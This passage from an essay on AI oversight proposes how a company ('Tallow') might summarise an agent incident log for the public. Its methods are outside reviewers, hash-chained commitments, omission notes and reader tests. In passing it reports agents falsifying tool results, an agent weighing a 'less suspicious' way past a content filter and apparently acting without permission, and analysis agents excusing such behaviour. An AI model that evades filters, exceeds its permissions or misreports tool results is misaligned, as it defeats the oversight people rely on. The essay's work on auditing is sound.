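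The outside reviewer has full access to the record and needs the right to disagree in public without Tallow's approval. The contract could let the reviewer publish a sentence such as "I have read the full record, and the summary understates the evidence that the agent knew it lacked permission." Tallow could still ask the reviewer to remove a secret, but not the disagreement. Tallow and the reviewer need to agree on this before the reviewer sees the record, while Tallow doesn't yet know whether the verdict will embarrass it.

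Someone also has to keep the originals, which can conflict with privacy rules. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that makes old log contents unrecoverable while preserving proof of each decision and its outcome. That is a reasonable way to protect patients' data, but a reviewer couldn't tell from what remains whether Tallow had summarized the agent's reasoning fairly. Tallow should erase the patients' details early and keep the reasoning for as long as anyone might dispute the summary.

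### What a cryptographic commitment can prove

Keeping the originals doesn't help much if Tallow could quietly edit them, so Tallow uses a cryptographic commitment to make edits detectable. It runs the log through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string, or fingerprint, and publishes the result. Changing even one letter of the log would change the fingerprint, so a reviewer who gets the log a year later can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one. In practice, nobody can work backward from the fingerprint to the log.

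Systems for recording agents usually chain the entries together. If rᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash function, the fingerprint of each entry is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Because each fingerprint depends on the previous one, changing or deleting an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate the chain, so aiAuthZ lets operators store the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

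Few agent systems have this kind of protection. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks logs from least to most protected: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained, and digitally signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed used any cryptographic or tamper-evident protection.

Commitments could also make omission notes more trustworthy. Tallow could commit to the name of the software when it publishes the summary, then reveal the name once the maker fixes the flaw. Readers could then check that the name matches the commitment. *Mandato* (2026) uses a similar method so that a company can disclose sensitive values later without storing personal data in bulk. Short secrets need extra protection because readers may be able to guess them. If Tallow commits to the name of one of its 200 customers, for example, a reader could hash all 200 names and see which one matches. Tallow should therefore add a long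 random string to the name before hashing it, and later reveal both together.

But although committing to a record can prove that it existed and hasn't changed, it doesn't automatically prove that the record is truthful or correct, according to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026). A commitment to the Hugging Face transcripts, for example, would have preserved the tool results that agents had falsified.

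A commitment also can't show that a log is complete, because no hash can reveal an action that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system that can show an auditor single events while keeping the rest encrypted, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* describes an auditor verifying "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator, but that can hold only for the entries in the chain. Zhao's solution is to compare the agent's log with one that the agent doesn't write, such as the record of a mail server that every message has to pass through.

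Finally, Tallow could commit to a perfect log and still publish the misleading summary. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that tamper evidence is meaningful because it covers the full account of a decision, "not a summary". Publishing a fingerprint may make a bad summary look more trustworthy to people who don't know what the fingerprint proves.

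### Objections to the procedure

An omission note can reveal the secret it is meant to protect. In its confidentiality policy, METR warns staff that confirming they don't have access to something "reveals information by exclusion", since a later refusal to answer will sound like a yes. When Tallow notes that it left out the name of some unpatched software, it likewise tells attackers that the flaw exists and is worth looking for.

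METR gives its staff standard answers to sensitive questions, and companies could similarly list the same categories of omission in every summary, with an entry for each. Readers would then learn nothing from seeing a category listed. This helps less when the entry itself must stay secret. Tallow could then put the note only in the confidential versions and have the outside reviewer state publicly whether anything important was missing. If even mentioning that the flaw exists were too dangerous, Tallow could delay that part of the summary until the maker fixed it.

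The checks also take time. If the full record takes three hours to read and a summary takes ten minutes, a test in which 40 people read the record and another 40 read the summary would take about 127 hours. A panel with five readers of the record and ten of the summary would take less than 17. Tallow could reserve the larger test for summaries that many people will rely on. In an emergency, a customer who needs to move its backups can't wait a week for better wording, so Tallow should publish the summary without a test, label it as unchecked and run the panel afterward.

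The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers depend on the originator for access, and METR admits that this dependence has affected its own judgment calls. A reviewer with the right to publish disagreement is unlikely to use it if they expect not to be invited back. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the reviewer from an approved list and paying the fee from a levy on the whole industry. Tallow would then have no say in who reviewed its next summary, though it could still delay handing over the record.

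An AI system that drafts the summary may share the agent's faults. METR's analysis agents made several plain errors, such as missing a large amount of data for a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They could also interpret an agent's behavior too generously. When an agent in the attack considered a method that would be "less suspicious", an analysis agent argued that the phrase referred to getting past a filter for malicious-looking content and wasn't very concerning. That reading may be right, but an editor who saw only the analysis wouldn't know to question it.

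The problem is common enough that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for research on verifying oversight that companies have handed to AI. According to the paper, developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, so people may struggle to understand the oversight itself.

Tallow could have a different company's model write the draft, but models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. It would be safer to require a link from every sentence to the relevant log entries, and to have a person read the entries around the most important choice, which in this case are those from the few minutes before the agent logged in. METR found that better instructions improved its analysis agents somewhat, but still thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of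 their errors.

### Publishing the evidence or reviewing it in confidence

This procedure assumes that Tallow should publish a summary and let a few people see the rest. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. She argues that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. People have tried to set up private exchanges between AI companies, but she reports that these are very hard to run.

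She also argues that scientists outside the companies would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from fast progress than the companies' employees do. She expects the industry to reach different safety standards if those scientists can join the discussion, which they can't do without the evidence.

Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, because they have limited time and companies have trade secrets to protect. The Hugging Face report, for example, described its methods but didn't include its code or the instructions that METR gave its analysis agents.

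The case for confidential review is that some evidence can't safely be published at all. A reviewer can read a working exploit or a patient's invoice without putting anyone at risk, and a company may hand over more if it knows the material will stay private. Outside reviewers can also be careful with secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, and has them refer to each model by a code name.

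Software might eventually let outsiders check private records without taking copies. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes a system in which an auditor's AI agent searches and reads a company's files through a limited set of commands. The company first signs a hash of the files, so it can't secretly change them during the audit. But the company still chooses which files to include, and the auditor must trust the AI agent's reading of them.

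The choice depends largely on whether readers are likely to disagree about what the evidence means. Tallow's outside reviewer can confirm that the flaw exists, and few people would need to see it for themselves. Whether the agent knew it lacked permission is a matter of judgment, and Tallow's own investigators disagree about it. Tallow should therefore publish the agent's two explanations and leave the exploit to confidential review.

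Checking a summary is harder when the disputed evidence is a trade secret, as in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, where readers had to rely on METR's interpretation even with a table of the missing evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to have two or three independently chosen reviewers read the material in confidence and publish separate conclusions. Readers would have more reason to trust a conclusion the reviewers shared than one from a single reviewer, and any disagreement would at least show them that the evidence was open to interpretation.

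Neither approach helps if nobody has collected the right evidence. Cotra thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are currently too vague to verify, and that producing better evidence is more urgent than checking them. Tallow's summary could match its record perfectly and still leave the regulator without an answer to an obvious question, such as whether other agents had used the same flaw.

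### Which parts people have tried

| Part of the procedure | Closest real example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Listing each claim with its evidence | Zhao's worksheet, filled in for an invented case | Proposed for agents |
| Generalizing before deleting | Pilán and colleagues' software, for personal information | Tested, but not on agents' logs |
| Noting omissions and reasons | METR's Hugging Face report | Tried, though not for every omission |
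| Giving the direction of each omission | None known | Proposed |
| Stating the scope | METR's Hugging Face report | Tried |
| Revising after new evidence | METR's drafts for OpenAI | Tried before publication |
| Comparing readers of the record and the summary | None known | Proposed |
| Preparing versions for different readers | Tearlines, and METR's private and public reports | Tried |
| Using an outside reader who can disagree in public | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Tried, but Anthropic could redact the reviews |
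| Committing to the log | Research systems such as *Agent Flight Recorder* | Built, but with no known use for a published oversight summary |

The reader test would be fairly easy to try on an existing report. METR's staff know what is in the private reports behind their May assessment, so they could agree on the answers to a few questions and then put those questions to ten people who have read only the public version.
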